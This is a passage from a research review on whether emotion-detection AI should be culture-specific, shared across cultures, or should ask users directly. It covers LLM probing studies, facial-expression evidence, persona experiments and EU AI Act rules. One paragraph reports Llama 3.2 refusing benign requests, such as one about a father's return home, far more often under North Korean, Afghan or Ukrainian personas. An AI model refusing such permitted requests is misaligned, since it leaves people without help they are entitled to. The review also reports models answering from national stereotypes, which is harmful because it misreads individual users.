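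| Spanish | *desanimado* (discouraged) 0.64, *desesperado* (desperate) 0.60, *angustiado* (distressed) 0.58, *molesto* (annoyed) 0.56, *decepcionado* (disappointed) 0.56 |

The difference is a matter of degree. *Molesto* was among the five nearest Spanish words in all three models, and *énervé* was on every French list. When Ries and colleagues combined all four languages in one network, Qwen3's words for "frustrated", "angry" and "sad" fell into a single cluster, so software using broad groups of emotions would lose the distinction.

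The study doesn't list Mandarin neighbours for "frustrated", but it compares English "proud" with Mandarin *zìháo* to test a prediction that the Mandarin word has more negative neighbours. Gemma 3's results fit the prediction best. The five words nearest to *zìháo* included "ashamed" and "guilty", while the English neighbours were all positive. In Ministral 3, "ashamed" was a neighbour of both words. In Qwen3, the only possibly negative neighbour of *zìháo* was *jiāo'ào*, which can mean either proud or arrogant. One clear case among three models is weak support for a difference that psychologists also dispute.

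A broader comparison by Ries and colleagues is more convincing. They checked each language's similarities against the colexification networks for the Indo-European and Sino-Tibetan families. In all three models, English, French and Spanish fitted the Indo-European clusters better, relative to the Sino-Tibetan ones, than Mandarin did. The differences were statistically significant (p = 0.011 for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and p = 0.031 for Ministral 3). So these multilingual models had not simply copied one language's emotions onto the rest.

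The same models also contained a structure common across languages. Words initially clustered mainly by language, and only 13 to 27 per cent of translation pairs shared a cluster in the middle layers. After the researchers statistically removed the general similarity between words of the same language, the figure rose to 61 to 81 per cent, compared with 16 to 21 per cent by chance. Advocates of a shared model need both the finding that related words from different languages cluster together and the finding that some local differences remain.

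### English values for Spanish words

The best argument against this reading comes from the same paper, where the probes recovered English valence scores for French and Spanish words better than the words' own scores. Ries and colleagues measured recovery by how much a probe's predictions reduced the number of bits needed to encode the scores, with smaller reductions for probes that needed a lot of data to predict well. Valence was easier to recover than arousal in every language and model. Mandarin valence was harder to recover in Ministral 3 than in the other two models, perhaps because its developers concentrated on European languages.

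They then replaced each word's own score with the English lexicon's score for the model's translation of it. To measure the effect, they calculated

(translated − own) / (English − own),

where each term is the compression that the probe achieved with that set of scores. If a probe compressed Spanish scores by 2 bits per example, English words by 4, and Spanish words with translated scores by 3, the translation would have recovered half of the gap.

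The pattern in the French and Spanish results did not hold for Mandarin. Translation made almost no difference in Ministral 3, and it made recovery worse in Qwen3 and in the early and middle layers of Gemma 3. The French and Spanish results alone could suggest that the models use Spanish words but organise them by English emotion concepts, which would be a serious problem for anyone who relied on a shared model.

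The French half of the result is weak because the French scores come from an automatically generated lexicon rather than from native speakers. The lexicon has about two million words and is part of a set for 91 languages that Havaldar and colleagues had criticised for relying on translations from English. The test therefore compared one set of English-derived scores with another. The French valence scores also varied little (a standard deviation of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for Spanish), which may have made them harder to predict for reasons unrelated to culture.

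The Spanish half is better, since native speakers did rate those words. But their lexicon covered only 80 per cent of the terms, and the translated scores were averaged over several possible translations, which may have made them less noisy. So only one of the two languages fairly clearly leans towards English. How well the models learn local emotion probably varies by language, depending on their training data.

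### When a model has the information but doesn't use it

Even a perfect probe would not show how a chatbot behaves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the property, and that later layers may never use the property to produce an answer. A stronger test is to remove the information and see whether the answers change. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues that did this and found no correlation between how easily a probe could recover a property and how much the model's performance depended on it.

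Ries and colleagues didn't run such a test, so a chatbot built on Qwen3 might still treat *frustrado* as anger.

Work on mythology shows how large the gap can be between what a model represents about a culture and what it can produce. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) tested 18 open models on figures from ten traditions, such as the supreme sky god in Finnish mythology. A probe of the models' internal activity identified the figure's culture 79 per cent of the time on average, although the spelling of the name alone was enough for 60 per cent. The models chose the right name from ten options 67 per cent of the time, but produced it themselves only 26 per cent of the time. The gap for emotion could be quite different, because identifying a culture is easier than recalling a name and emotions don't have a single correct answer.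 But a developer who had seen only the probe's results would have greatly overestimated how well the models could name the figures.

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models gave more locally appropriate answers when an English prompt stated the cultural context than when a prompt in the local language left it out, but stating the context also made the answers more stereotyped. A shared model might therefore need to be told where a user comes from, and it might then respond to a stereotype of a Mexican or Korean instead of the actual user.

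*The Masked Advantage* (2026) covered 13 locales and about 80 models, and separated how well a model handles a language from how well it retrieves local knowledge in that language. In nearly all settings, using the local language gave models better access to local knowledge, but their weaker general ability in that language often hid the advantage. If emotion works the same way, developers could improve a shared model's reading of distress in Spanish or Amharic by improving its general ability in those languages, without building a separate emotion model.

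### Small populations and scarce data

Separate models also need separate data. Suppose a small population has 400 labelled messages and 5 per cent of them express distress. A model trained only on these would have 20 examples of distress. A shared model could also learn from other populations' examples, at the risk of learning meanings that don't quite fit this one.

Whether that risk is worth taking depends partly on the number of local raters. In an invented example, "depressed" has a valence of −0.6 worldwide but −0.7 in one population, so using the worldwide score gives an error of 0.1. The average of *n* local ratings has a typical error of *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of individual ratings. If *s* is 0.4, eight raters give a typical error of 0.14, and the local score is the better choice only with more than 16. Mohammad's English lexicon had about eight raters per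 entry, so a local lexicon with the same number could easily make this score worse.

But if the true difference were 0.3, two local raters would be enough. The data-scarcity argument therefore gets weaker as the difference between populations grows. Developers can also start from the shared score and move it towards the local average as they collect more local ratings.

Something similar works for whole models. Halmai and Gosztolya (2026), in *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, trained a speech model on about 100 hours of English recordings and then adapted it with small amounts of Taiwanese Mandarin. For comparison, they trained another on about 100 hours of Mandarin alone. They scored each model by how well its predictions correlated with listeners' ratings of new Mandarin recordings:

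| | 100 hours of Mandarin only | English, then a little Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.606 | 0.624 (10 hours) |
| Valence | 0.365 | 0.362 (20 hours) |

Two hours of Mandarin recordings were enough to match the Mandarin-only model on arousal. Valence took 20 hours, and neither model predicted it well. Wu and colleagues and Ries and colleagues found the reverse in text, where valence was the easier of the two, so developers can't assume that a dimension that transfers well in one medium will transfer well in another. Halmai and Gosztolya tested only one pair of languages, both with plenty of recordings.

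Pooling data doesn't guarantee that small populations get a good model, either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which AI models correctly answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12 per cent of those about Ethiopia. A population that contributes little to the training data may benefit from everyone else's examples, but the model may still follow the majority's usage where the two differ.

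The speech experiment suggests a way round this, but it also weakens the case for using an identical model everywhere. Before adaptation, the English model's correlations on Mandarin development recordings were roughly 0.05 to 0.1 lower than the Mandarin-only model's. Adapting the English model with Mandarin recordings closed that gap, but the adapted model is culture-specific, even though most of its emotion training came from English.

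## The case for inferring less and asking the person

Culture-specific and shared models both guess what someone feels from their words, face or voice. A third position is that guessing is itself the problem, and that a system should infer less, ask more and adapt to the individual. People within any one population show their feelings in such different ways that even an excellent model of that population may be wrong about the person using it.

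The late-evening message said, "I think too much at night and I don't sleep." People use those words for everything from ordinary worries to serious illness, yet a detector has to classify them as a sign of danger or not. A chatbot could instead ask what the thoughts are about, how long this has been going on and, if the answers are worrying, whether the person has thought about suicide. With the person's own explanation, it wouldn't need to know what "thinking too much" usually means in Zimbabwe.

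### How often faces match feelings

The best-known evidence for this position is about faces. Lisa Feldman Barrett, whose theory of emotion concepts Bann and Bryson started from, reviewed it with four other scientists in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019). They examined the common belief that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a recognisable facial expression. For a scowl to reveal anger, people must scowl most of the time when they are angry (reliability) and rarely when they are not (specificity), and this must hold across situations and cultures (generalisability).

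The link between emotions and their expected facial expressions is weak. In a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, people made the expected face in an average of only 22 per cent of emotional episodes, and the figure for individual emotions ranged from 11 to 35 per cent. The correlation between the intensity of the expression and a measure of the emotion averaged 0.31. These results are better than chance, but a system that relied on the expected face would miss almost four in five episodes.

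Specificity is largely unknown, because most studies don't report how often people make a face without feeling the matching emotion. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, Barrett points out that people also scowl when they are concentrating. People can also feel an emotion without making the matching face. In one field study of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight produced the eye-wrinkling smile that many psychologists regard as the sign of real happiness, and all eight did so while interacting with someone.

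Software also has to detect facial movements correctly before it can interpret them. Barrett and colleagues report that programs agreed with expert coders more than 90 per cent of the time on well-lit, posed, front-facing images. In a 2017 contest with less controlled images, accuracy fell below 83 per cent and F1 below 0.65. Newer programs are probably better, but even a perfect record of someone's facial movements would be poor evidence of their feelings if the two are only weakly linked.

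Posed faces can make the link between expression and feeling look stronger than it is. People asked to show anger come much closer to the textbook expression than they do when they are angry, perhaps because they are acting out a stereotype. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, warn that researchers often confuse how people respond to a face with how accurately they read the feeling behind it. Even professional actors vary when they work from a detailed scenario. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* found that they portrayed only three of 13 emotions with moderate reliability and specificity.

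Other researchers think faces reveal more than this. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used reactions to 2,185 videos and found that facial movements had largely the same meaning in North America, Europe and Japan. People's expressions predicted the average feeling a video produced very accurately. But these were averages over many viewers, and individuals varied widely. If a hundred people watch a sad film, their faces together may show that it is sad, even if one woman's face shows very little. A clinic needs to know how that woman feels, and the average doesn't show this.

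The argument is weaker for text, because people can say far more about their situation in words than with a frown. Still, when readers in the UK and Ireland judged what the writers of social media posts had felt, they often disagreed with the writers themselves, even though they all shared a first language.

Barrett and colleagues point out that no objective measure, whether of the brain, the heart or the skin, reliably identifies an emotion, so researchers have to check their inferences against somebody's judgement, most often the person's own report. When developers report accuracy for any medium, they therefore usually mean agreement with an answer that someone gave when asked. If the person is present and willing to talk, the system could ask them instead of predicting their answer.

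### When a nationality becomes a caricature

Developers might tell a model where a person comes from to improve its guess about what they feel, but the model may then respond to a stereotype of their country rather than to the person.

Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025), in *From Anger to Joy*, looked for such stereotypes in four language models (Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini). They told each model to adopt the identity of a person from one of 110 countries, 22 from each of the United Nations' five regional groups. They then gave it a short description of an event and asked for the main emotion that person would feel. The 7,665 events came from ISEAR, an international survey in which students described occasions when they had felt joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame or guilt. Kamruzzaman and colleagues ran the whole experiment with three wordings of the instruction.

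The models predicted shame more often for people from Asia-Pacific countries, fear and joy more often for Africans, and embarrassment and regret more often for Western Europeans. For a big fight with one's parents, Gemma answered "anger" as an American and "sadness" as a Zambian. For a heated discussion with a spouse about a new house, Llama answered "anxiety" as an American but "shame" as a Chinese person, and its output cited a conflict with Confucian values of family unity.

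Most of the regional differences were statistically significant, but that is a low bar when each model gives up to half a million answers per region. Nor do they prove that the models were stereotyping, since people in some countries might really feel more shame about the same events. To check, Kamruzzaman and colleagues limited the models to the survey's seven emotions and compared their answers with what the writers from 16 countries had reported. The table gives the share of events for which the models chose the writer's emotion, averaged over the four models:

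| Emotion | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | Australia, 0.85 | Zambia, 0.98 |
| Sadness | China, 0.75 | Austria, 0.95 |
| Fear | China, 0.59 | Austria, 0.82 |
| Guilt | China, 0.47 | Australia, 0.87 |
| Anger | Sweden, 0.33 | Malawi, 0.66 |
| Disgust | Zambia, 0.31 | Spain, 0.70 |
| Shame | Australia and USA, 0.20 | Malawi, 0.65 |

The models associated Asia-Pacific countries with shame, but their match on shame for China was only 0.34, meaning they missed about two thirds of the occasions when Chinese writers had felt it. This is better evidence of caricature than the regional differences are, because the models seem to have learned that shame is common in these countries without learning what people there are ashamed of.

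Adding the writer's sex raised the match for anger and disgust among men and for sadness and fear among women. For Malawian men, the figure for anger rose from 0.66 to 0.78. But these figures count only events that had made the writer angry. A model that predicted anger more often for all men would score higher even if it was wrong about the men who felt something else, so the gain may come only from stereotyping.

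Assigning a model a nationality can also make it refuse to answer. Llama 3.2 refused 27 per cent of requests when playing a North Korean, including one about the joy of a father's return home after a long illness. It refused about 9 per cent as an Afghan and 6 per cent as a Ukrainian. This is probably a fault of particular models, since Llama 3.2 was small, with 3 billion parameters, and GPT-4o mini refused nothing. But a support service that passed users' nationalities to such a model could refuse to help people from war zones more often than others.

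### The writer's country and the reader's

Kamruzzaman and colleagues varied the model's persona. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (Turdubaeva and Lee, 2026) varied both the persona and the country the event came from, to test whether a model identifies people's emotions better when its persona is from the same country.

Turdubaeva and Lee also used ISEAR, drawing 50 events for each of the seven emotions from each of 15 countries, for a total of 5,250 events. Six models were given every event 15 times, once in the role of a person from each country, and had to label it with one of the seven emotions. Turdubaeva and Lee scored the 472,500 answers against the emotion the writer had reported. All the text was in English, much of it translated, so that language would not vary with country.

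The writer's country affected accuracy much more than the persona's country did. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 0.62 for Chinese events to 0.80 for Austrian and Malawian ones, but only from 0.72 to 0.75 across personas. Matching the persona's country to the writer's barely helped. Averaged over the 15 countries, GPT-4o scored 0.74 with matching personas, and it also scored 0.74 over all pairs. Compared with the average persona, the matching one did better for six countries, worse for five and the same for four.

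China was the most promising case for matching, because all six models did worst on Chinese events by a clear margin:

| Model | All events, all personas | Chinese events, all personas | Chinese events, Chinese persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
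| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The Chinese persona helped four models, but it closed less than half the gap in each. It made Qwen, which a Chinese company developed, slightly worse. In a separate test, telling DeepSeek which country the writer came from made no material difference.

One Chinese writer felt disgust on seeing girls "dressed up like Americans", and another felt anger when South Korea won more gold medals than China. GPT-4o labelled both reactions "joy" under each of the five personas that Turdubaeva and Lee list. Most Chinese people presumably don't feel disgust at American clothes, so a better model of the average Chinese person might well have made the same mistake, but asking the writer would have avoided it.

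In the study, the models were asked what "you" would feel, not what the writer felt. A model that imitated a Finn perfectly could therefore give a true answer about Finns and still lose marks on an event described by a Chinese writer. Matching the two countries should then have helped a lot, but it didn't. The survey also dates from the 1990s, its participants were students, and the models date from 2024, so the exact scores are weak evidence about current systems. Differences in translation or in the kinds of events people described could also explain some of the gap between countries.

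Turdubaeva and Lee recommend that systems learn or infer a user's cultural background and include it in the prompt, but their own results give this little support. Together, the two studies suggest that including a nationality in the prompt can change a model's answers without making them much more accurate. Turdubaeva and Lee also suggest letting users specify their cultural identity, which at least lets the person decide which group, if any, describes them.

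### Calibrating to one person

A system can also learn how a particular user's words relate to that user's feelings. Suppose a wellbeing app scores someone's messages for distress from 0 to 10 and sometimes asks them to rate their distress on the same scale. If their ratings average two points higher than the app's, the app can raise its later scores for this user.

It shouldn't add the full two points straight away, because a few check-ins could differ from the scores by chance. A standard statistical approach is to multiply the average gap by

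*n* / (*n* + *σ*² / *τ*²),

where *n* is the number of check-ins, *σ* is the typical random variation from one check-in to the next and *τ* is how much the true gap varies between users. If *σ* is 2 and *τ* is 1, the multiplier is *n* / (*n* + 4). The app would add 1 point after four check-ins and 1.5 points after twelve.

This avoids the problem with group B in the earlier example, whose lower scores could have meant either milder distress or milder wording. The ratings distinguish between the two without the app having to identify group B.

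However, calibration can't help someone who opens the app for the first time in a crisis. If it relies only on a user's past messages, it can also treat depression as the user's normal state, because someone who has been depressed for a year will have a year of gloomy messages. Asking avoids this, but only if people answer honestly. An app calibrated to someone who always plays down their distress would learn to underestimate it. People may also use the scale differently, so that one person's 6 is another's 8.

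### What the law forbids and what it requires

The European Union has turned some of these doubts into law. *Article 5* of its AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. *Recital 44*, one of the Act's introductory notes, cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems, because emotional expression varies considerably across cultures and situations, and even within one individual. It lists their main shortcomings as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three that Barrett and colleagues had identified. It also mentions the imbalance of power at work and in education, where people may find it hard to refuse.

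The ban took effect in February 2025. In *Prohibited practices*, Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) gives two examples of banned uses: a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger, and a system that monitors the attention of students or teachers. Breaking the rules can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*. Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement action when it reviewed the bans in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

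The ban is much narrower than the recital's reasoning might suggest. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, a later article in the same Future of Privacy Forum series, explains that the ban applies only when all of its conditions are met. It therefore doesn't cover a companion app that someone uses at home. The medical exception also exempts camera-based therapy tools. That makes sense if such tools do enough good to justify their errors, but a face is no easier to read in a clinic than in an office.

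Text is the largest gap in the Act's ban on emotion recognition. *Recital 18*, on the website ai-act-law.eu, defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. *Article 3*, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as facial images. The ban in Article 5 doesn't itself mention biometric data, but the European Commission interprets it in its guidelines as limited to such data. According to the law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, the guidelines place systems that infer emotions from written text outside the ban. Typing rhythm, however, is behaviour, and HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition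 systems in workplaces* reports that the guidelines count inference from keystrokes as prohibited. An employer's chatbot may therefore label an employee as depressed because of what they wrote, but not because of how they typed it. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could still disagree.

Other laws require companies to look for distress. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring them to crisis services. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service and to use evidence-based methods for measuring such thoughts.

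In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, proposed a broader duty for providers of human-like AI services. Its draft rules would require them to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user explicitly threatened suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation and the provider would have to contact a guardian or emergency contact.

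The American laws are fairly compatible with inferring less, because they concern what users express. An operator could comply by recognising a statement about suicide and asking about it, without scoring anyone's mood. But a service that only did this would miss people who never make such a statement, including the patients in Wenzhou who report chest tightness instead. The Chinese draft would do more to cover them, but a provider could hardly comply with it without inferring emotions.

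### People who don't answer

The main objection to asking is that the people in most danger may not reply, or may say they are fine. Someone in crisis may be too exhausted or ashamed to explain, or may fear the loss of face that the Wenzhou psychiatrists describe. Barrett and colleagues, who are sceptical of reading emotions from faces, also accept that self-reports can fail. People may be unaware of an emotion or unable to put it into words (alexithymia).

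Better questions can help with some of this. A person who would deny being suicidal may readily talk about sleep, headaches or quarrels at home, and a chatbot can start there. It can also explain who will see the answers, since people may reasonably hide their thoughts if they fear an employer or relative will find out. But no wording will get an honest answer from everyone, so a system that treated "I'm fine" as proof of safety would be dangerous.

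A related objection is that a system that infers nothing can't notice indirect signs of distress, so it won't know when to ask. A clinic can avoid this problem by asking every patient the same questions. A chatbot that asked about suicide in every conversation would soon lose its users, so it needs some inference to decide when to ask. That inference can be much less accurate than one used to decide whether to call someone's family, because an unnecessary question usually does less harm than an unnecessary call.

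The benefit of asking depends heavily on honest answers. In Group B, an alarm at a score of 6 detects only half of the people at risk. Suppose the chatbot instead asks people whether they are at risk whenever their score reaches 5, and acts only if they say yes. It would ask 84 per cent of those at risk, but if only 60 per cent of them answered truthfully, it would detect about 50 per cent of those at risk, no better than the alarm.

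The system does better if it keeps the alarm at 6 and asks only people who score between 5 and 6. The alarm still detects 50 per cent of people at risk, and the question finds about 60 per cent of the 34 per cent who score in that range. This raises recall to about 70 per cent, so the system misses about 295 of every 1,000 people at risk instead of 500. It would also question about 136 of every 1,000 people not at risk in group A, and 341 in group C, whose members speak more dramatically. These figures also assume that people with milder wording are as willing to disclose as everyone else, and they may well not be.

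Asking works less well in content moderation. A moderator often has only a single public post to go on, and a platform can't talk with everyone who writes something gloomy. The platform could send a private message offering help, but many people won't reply, and the moderator will still have to decide what to do about the post.

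## How much an emotion label's meaning differs between populations

A moderator who sees only one public post, or a chatbot whose user won't answer questions, has to work from the words alone. In these cases, one emotion model can serve everyone only if words like "sad" mean much the same in each population. Two lines of research on this seem to conflict. In a comparison of English and Japanese surveys, people agreed closely on specific emotions but not at all on arousal. In fieldwork with small-scale societies, people agreed on how pleasant an expression was but rarely gave it the expected emotion word.

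### Two thousand videos in English and Japanese

For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, researchers showed people 2,185 short videos of events such as births, funerals, accidents and practical jokes. The survey was taken in English by 1,332 people and in Japanese by 61. The English group was not a sample of native speakers, since it included 96 people from Portugal and 94 from Poland. Most participants picked the emotions they had felt from a list of 34 and rated the intensity of each from 1 to 100. Another 118 rated the valence and arousal of their response from 1 to 9.

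Two people in the same country often react differently to the same video, so a raw correlation between countries would be low even if culture made no difference. To adjust for this, the researchers drew one rating per video at random from each group, correlated the two sets across the videos, and divided the result by the highest correlation that the disagreement within each group would allow:

adjusted correlation = *r*(between groups) / √(*r*(within English) × *r*(within Japanese))

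In an invented example, two English-survey participants' fear ratings correlate at 0.36 and two Japanese participants' at 0.25. The ceiling is √(0.36 × 0.25) = 0.30. If the correlation between the groups is 0.27, the adjusted figure is 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.9. A figure of 0.9 therefore means that people disagree only slightly more across the groups than within them, though any two individuals may still disagree a lot.

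Many emotions exceeded 0.9, including fear, sadness, amusement and interest, and joy reached 0.89. Valence reached only 0.74, and arousal was close to zero, at −0.065.

These ratings describe how a video made people feel, not what an emotion word means. If both groups report sadness at the same funeral, their words for it apply to similar occasions, but being sad could still be more unpleasant in one country. The correlation would not show this, because it would stay the same if every Japanese rating were 20 points lower. The researchers also found the videos by searching for phrases and situations related to their 34 categories, so a Japanese feeling without an English name was unlikely to appear. Depression, hopelessness and shame were not among the 21 kinds of feeling they identified in both surveys.

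The arousal result is hard to accept at face value. It implies that the English group's arousal ratings don't help predict the Japanese group's, even though both groups felt fear at largely the same videos and fear is not a calm state. The researchers see arousal as a more culture-specific judgement, and they cite earlier comparisons of English and Japanese speakers that support this view. But the Japanese participants may have understood the arousal scale differently. There were also only 1,797 Japanese ratings of valence and arousal, so at least 388 videos had none, and at most 898 had the two ratings needed to measure agreement within Japan.

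Five of the 16 authors worked for Hume AI and six for Google Research, which partly funded the work. Hume's software measures specific emotions, so the company benefits if those emotions are more consistent across cultures than valence and arousal.

Most of the apparent difference in meaning between American and Japanese facial expressions was a difference in how strongly people moved their faces. The researchers trained a model on American facial reactions to predict how a video made the average viewer feel. When they applied it to Japanese reactions, its predictions had a correlation of 0.01 with what Japanese viewers reported. After they rescaled the intensity of expressions within each country, the correlation rose to 0.67, compared with 0.80 for a model trained in Japan. Expressions of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were over 60 per cent more pronounced in North America and Europe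 than in Japan.

### Faces in Tanzania, voices in Namibia

For decades, many psychologists thought that people everywhere recognised the same basic emotions in faces. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes an early study in Papua New Guinea in which people showed how they would look if, for example, their child had died. Americans identified the expressions very accurately. Since 2008, other researchers have returned to small-scale societies with tasks that give participants fewer hints.

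Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues (2020), in *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, showed six posed faces to 43 Hadza adults in northern Tanzania and 45 adults in the United States, and asked what each person was feeling. Participants answered in their own words. The table gives the share who offered the expected emotion:

| Face | Expected emotion | United States | Hadza |
|---|---|---|---|
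| Scowl | Anger | 69% | 67% |
| Smile | Happiness | 78% | 44% |
| Wide eyes | Surprise | 76% | 15% |
| Pout | Sadness | 76% | 12% |
| Wide-eyed gasp | Fear | 67% | 7% |
| Wrinkled nose | Disgust | 69% | 0% |

Even the result for anger is weaker than it looks, because Hadza participants also applied their word for anger to about a quarter of the pouts and a fifth of the gasps. Although 12 per cent called the pout sad, 42 per cent said the person was crying, so they weren't baffled by it. *What we can learn about emotion by talking with the Hadza* (2023) points out that cultures differ in whether they treat things like bodily sensations and actions as part of an emotion. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about what counts as an answer to "What is this person feeling?"

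In a second experiment, participants heard a short story about an emotional event and chose which of two faces matched it. Hadza participants picked the expected face 77 to 80 per cent of the time when the faces differed in valence, 62 per cent when they differed only in arousal, and 64 per cent when they differed in neither. Guessing would have given 50 per cent. A difference in valence therefore helped them pick the expected face, but a difference in arousal alone didn't.

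Sounds gave a similar result. For *Cultural Relativity in Perceiving Emotion From Vocalizations*, Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014) played laughs, screams, sighs and other sounds portraying nine emotions to 24 Himba people from remote villages in Namibia and 24 Americans. Himba participants recognised laughter slightly more often than Americans did, and they sometimes labelled screams as fear, though they used "fear" for many other sounds too. For each of the other seven emotions, they gave the expected label less than 5 per cent of the time. Their answers had the right valence 50 per cent of the time and the right arousal 37 per cent of the time, compared with 75 and 73 per cent for Americans.

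The psychologist Carlos Crivelli and colleagues found that adolescents in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea took the gasping face as a sign that someone was about to attack. Simhon, Meiran and colleagues (2025) review this fieldwork in *Beyond Valence and Arousal* and conclude that people in different cultures agree reliably on valence and arousal but not on emotion labels. They are probably right about valence, but the evidence on arousal is mixed. Trobriand Islanders' arousal ratings largely matched Americans', but the results for the Hadza and Himba were much weaker.

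### How both results could be true

Video viewers reported their own feelings, while Hadza and Himba participants interpreted a stranger's face or voice. A Hadza woman and an American could both fear the same snake and still disagree about whether a gasp shows fear.

They also answered in different ways. People given a list of 34 emotions can see which distinctions the researchers care about, and people choosing between two faces can succeed by matching a pleasant story to a pleasant face. Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014) argue in *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal* that evidence of universality depends on such cues. The Hadza results support this, because people who did both tasks agreed more with the expected answers when they had only two faces to choose from, even after a correction for guessing. But forced choice can't explain all of the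 agreement between the English and Japanese surveys, because people with 34 options and no limit on how many to pick could not have agreed so well by elimination alone.

The material mattered too, because a video of a funeral shows what has happened, while a photograph of a pout doesn't. Americans and other English speakers had also acted out the faces and sounds, so a low score could mean that Himba people don't know American acting conventions. Real faces may contain more information than observers notice. Simhon and colleagues filmed 110 Israeli students with ordinary, near-infrared and thermal cameras while the students watched five kinds of video. Their software identified the kind of video correctly 44 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance, and valence and arousal could not fully explain this accuracy. But the study covered only one population, so it could not show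 whether the same patterns would work in Tanzania.

The video participants all had webcams and internet access, and many had probably seen some of the same films. Among the Hadza, people with more schooling were more likely to match the gasping face with fear. The close agreement between the English and Japanese surveys is therefore good evidence about people in connected, industrialised societies, but weaker for humanity as a whole.

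### Fifty-seven emotions in English and Korean

Text-based systems depend on how words relate to each other, which studies using faces and videos don't test directly. For *Cross-Cultural Emotion Concept Representation*, Kwon, Houlihan and Phillips asked 839 native English speakers and 369 native Korean speakers to rate how similar the two emotions in a pair were, from 0 to 100. The 57 emotions formed 1,596 pairs, with an average of about 16 English and 14 Korean ratings per pair.

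The rank correlation between the two groups was 0.72. Squaring this gives the share of variation that the two sets of rankings have in common, about 52 per cent, which leaves about 48 per cent unshared.

Some of that 48 per cent is noise rather than cultural difference. An average of 14 or 16 ratings is still noisy, and this correlation, unlike the one in the video study, isn't adjusted for noise. If noise limited the highest possible correlation to, say, 0.85, the adjusted figure would be 0.72 / 0.85 ≈ 0.85, and only about 28 per cent would be unshared. The 0.72 therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.9 for English and Japanese.

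English and Korean speakers both separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, as Jackson and colleagues' analysis of 2,474 languages would suggest. The differences were often among the unpleasant emotions. English speakers placed "unhappiness" near despair and hopelessness, while Korean speakers placed its translation near anger and exasperation. A system that assumed the English placement might respond to an irritated Korean customer as if they were in despair.

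But translation could partly explain this. Kwon and colleagues started with English words, and 25 translators agreed on the Korean equivalents only 66.5 per cent of the time on average. Four bilingual experts then made the final choices. If the Korean word they chose for "unhappiness" is closer in meaning to "dissatisfaction", its association with anger comes from that choice of word, and another translation might have been closer to despair.

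Korean speakers also gave moderate similarity ratings to pairs that English speakers considered quite different, such as happiness and regret. Kwon and colleagues interpret this as a more interconnected set of emotion concepts. It could also reflect a response style, if Koreans tend to avoid the ends of a rating scale whatever the question. That wouldn't explain the difference in "unhappiness", because avoiding the ends of a scale doesn't change which words are rated most similar.

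Kwon and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. With Korean prompts, both models' ratings correlated at 0.88 with those of English speakers, but only at 0.75 (GPT-4o) and 0.77 (Claude) with those of Korean speakers. Copying the English speakers' ratings would have given a correlation of about 0.72 with the Korean speakers' ratings, so prompting in Korean gained very little. These models date from 2024, and current ones may do better.

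### Twitter and Weibo

Social media posts show how people use emotion words when no researcher has prompted them. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (Cho, Pang and colleagues, 2024) compared Twitter users in the United States with users of Weibo, a similar Chinese platform. The researchers matched 2,191 users from each platform by age and gender. They then averaged the valence and arousal scores of the words in each post, using an earlier version of Mohammad's lexicon for the English posts and a translation of it for the Chinese posts.

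On both platforms, posts further from neutral valence had higher arousal, but the slope was steeper in the United States:

| | Twitter | Weibo |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in arousal per unit of negative valence | 0.573 | 0.404 |
| Rise in arousal per unit of positive valence | 0.181 | 0.086 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that Americans express emotion more intensely. That fits the preference for excitement that Tsai reports, but the differences are small in absolute terms. As a post's valence moves from neutral to 0.1 below it, arousal rises by 0.057 on Twitter and 0.040 on Weibo, on a one-unit scale.

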